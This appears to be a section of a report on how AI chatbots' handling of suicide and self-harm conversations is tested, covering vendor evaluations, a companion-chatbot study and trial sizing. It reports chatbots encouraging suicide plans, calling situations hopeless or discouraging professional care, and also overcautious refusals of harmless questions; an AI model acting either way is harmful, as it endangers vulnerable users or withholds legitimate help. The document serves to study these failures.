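The API scores are for the model without a system prompt, as other companies receive it before adding their own instructions. The Claude.ai scores are for the model with Anthropic's system prompt but without the other safeguards the company uses in production. In November, Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2 (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)).

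The single-message test is nearly useless for comparing these models because they all get almost everything right. They fall short of a perfect score in the long conversations, where the system prompt also makes a large difference. Fable 5.1 scored 60% without a system prompt and 94% with one. A developer who builds a companion app on the API with a careless system prompt can't expect the results Anthropic gets on its own site.

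A conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 40% of the replies were unsafe. If each reply in a ten-reply conversation had an independent 95% chance of being appropriate, the pass rate would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

The margins of error are also wide. A margin of 14 points would fit a test of roughly 50 conversations. If the test was that size, the gap between Fable 5's 100% and Fable 5.1's 94% on Claude.ai is about three conversations. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 50 conversations is compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%.

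Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86% on long conversations in late 2025, also without a system prompt. Anthropic updates its tests regularly, so the drop to 60% may partly reflect harder scenarios. Some of the drop may also reflect worse performance. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged "some regressions" in this area and said that changes to the Claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with them.

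Anthropic also measures how often its models refuse harmless questions about suicide and self-harm. Fable 5.1 refused none on the API and 0.45% on Claude.ai. The refusal rate is a good check against excessive caution, but it isn't a false positive rate for detection, because a chatbot could answer every question about suicide prevention and still add an unnecessary helpline number each time.

#### OpenAI's hard cases

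OpenAI tested an update to GPT-5 in October 2025 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. In automated grading, 91% of the new model's replies fully met OpenAI's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad replies, so the 9% failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

On another set of tests, with a lower requirement, OpenAI gave the same two versions scores of 0.933 and 0.874 for conversations about self-harm intent. OpenAI says a reply passes if an LLM grader finds nothing in it that the company's policy disallows. If the student wrote that they wanted to die and the chatbot answered with a bland remark about getting some rest, the reply might pass this test and fail the stricter one.

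OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests drawn from real use and from people trying to provoke bad behaviour. That result covers many kinds of harm, so it doesn't provide an updated self-harm score to compare with the 91%.

OpenAI also estimated that the 2025 update reduced inadequate replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real traffic. This estimate is closer to what users experience than a test of hard cases, but the company has to find the relevant conversations before it can grade the replies. If its detection missed the student's message, the estimate would leave out the reply.

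#### An outside comparison

Independent testers usually have to work through an API, which may behave differently from the app people use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce, an AI research organisation, special access to study the differences. OpenAI and Anthropic also shared anonymised information about how people talk to their chatbots about mental health, which Transluce used to make its simulated users more realistic.

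A study published in August 2026 tested 77 versions of AI models in more than 50,000 conversations. Newer models were much better at responding to an obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. A test made up only of plain disclosures would therefore miss most of the remaining failures.

### Recognising a crisis and responding safely

A chatbot can recognise that someone is suicidal and still reply harmfully. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured recognition and harmful replies separately in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. Most of the team works for Singapore's media and technology regulator. They tested the public versions of two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, and four general chatbots, using six simulated users aged 13 to 68.

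Each user appeared in two versions, one with passive suicidal thoughts and the other with an explicit plan. There were 960 conversations, each with 20 turns. An LLM judge rated whether the chatbot had recognised the risk, partly recognised it or missed it. It also counted harmful behaviours, such as agreeing that a situation was hopeless, discouraging professional care or encouraging a plan.

| Chatbot | Full recognition, passive thoughts | Full recognition, explicit plan | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
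|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 76.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 96.7% | 35.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 70.0% | 82.5% |
| Character.AI (three characters) | 61.7–88.3% | 16.7–28.3% | 85.0–92.5% |

Grok recognised passive suicidal thoughts in every conversation, yet 65% of those conversations contained at least five harmful behaviours. So did every Grok conversation involving an explicit plan. Claude recognised plans less consistently than GPT-5.5 but behaved harmfully less often overall. Ranking these chatbots by recognition alone would put Grok close to Claude, despite a large difference in safety.

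The companion apps often responded without judgment, but they made crisis referrals in only 5% of conversations about passive suicidal thoughts and 18% of those about a plan. The general chatbots did so in 83% and 97%.

The lower recognition of explicit plans is surprising, since a plan is normally easier to spot than a passive wish. Part of the drop may come from the scoring. A conversation can't count as fully recognised if the chatbot misses even one message about a plan, and most of these messages are in the explicit-plan version.

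Every simulated user in the experiment was suicidal, so it has no false positive rate. Six experts reviewed the judge's definitions but didn't check its ratings of the conversations. The judge, GPT-5.4, comes from the same company as one of the chatbots. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one judge could introduce bias, but a modest bias probably wouldn't explain a gap as large as the one between Grok and Claude.

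A cautious reply isn't always a good one either. Stamatis and colleagues asked several models 30 questions about suicide and measured how often each gave a direct answer. On the questions that clinicians considered very low-risk, such as how many people die by suicide in the US each year, the GPT-5 models always answered directly, while Ash did so 5% of the time. Ash's less direct replies could be sensible in an app for people in distress, or needlessly avoidant. The researchers say they can't tell which without clinicians rating the replies.

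### Results for different groups of users

None of these tests reports a detector's sensitivity and false positive rate for separate groups of users.

| Test | What it measures | Measure of excessive caution | Results by user group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash audit | Missed cases and delivery of crisis resources | The judge's false alarms | None in the main results |
| VERA-MH | Recognition and quality of replies | Ratings for unnecessary concern | None |
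| Claude tests, September 2026 | Quality of replies | Refusals of harmless questions | None, and seven languages combined |
| OpenAI's hard cases, October 2025 | Quality of replies | None | None |
| Companion-chatbot test | Recognition and harmful behaviours | None | Harmful behaviours for each simulated user |

The companion-chatbot test comes closest, but its results can't show how age or sex affects safety. When the simulated user had an explicit plan, the companion apps averaged 29 harmful behaviours per conversation with a 68-year-old widow and 9 with a 26-year-old woman. The two users also had different histories, problems and ways of talking, and each was the only one of her age and sex. A fair comparison would need many users in each group, or pairs that differed only in age.

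The studies by Proebsting and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues compared identity groups, but neither measured how many genuine cases a working product misses in each group.

An audit like Ash's could do this if it were much larger. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of the users and 1% of its conversations involve risk. To find 60 genuine cases from that group, reviewers would have to read 60,000 randomly sampled conversations, a hundred times as many as the psychologists read.

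### Whether people are safer

Detection scores measure whether a system detected the risk, and response scores measure whether experts or an LLM judge approved of its response. Neither measures whether the person was better off afterwards. The Ash audit counted a conversation as a success if a hotline number appeared, but none of the 53 adults in Ajmani and colleagues' survey reported contacting a helpline after their conversation. Stamatis and colleagues say they evaluated safety behaviour, not clinical benefit. VERA-MH's developers don't know whether a better score on their test leads to better outcomes for real users.

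Comparing flagged users with everyone else wouldn't show whether the chatbot's response helps, because flagged users are at higher risk to begin with. The best evidence would come from a randomised trial. Withholding all help from one group would be unethical, but a company could compare two responses it already considers acceptable, such as a helpline banner alone and the same banner followed by a question about what makes it hard to call the helpline.

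The size of the trial depends on what it measures. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a common approximation for the number of people in each group is:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average rate of the outcome across the two groups and d is the difference between them. Suppose 5% of flagged users would attempt suicide in the following year and a better response would lower that to 4%. With these invented rates, the study would need about 6,900 people per group. If the outcome were instead whether users talked to a friend, relative or helpline within a week, and the better response raised that rate from 20% to 25%, about 1,100 people per group would be enough.

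A product with hundreds of millions of users could recruit enough participants. Learning what happened to them would be harder, because it requires their consent and contact after the conversation ends. People in the worst condition would be the least likely to reply, so researchers would also need permission to check health records. They would also need a plan for helping anyone whose answers showed they were in danger.
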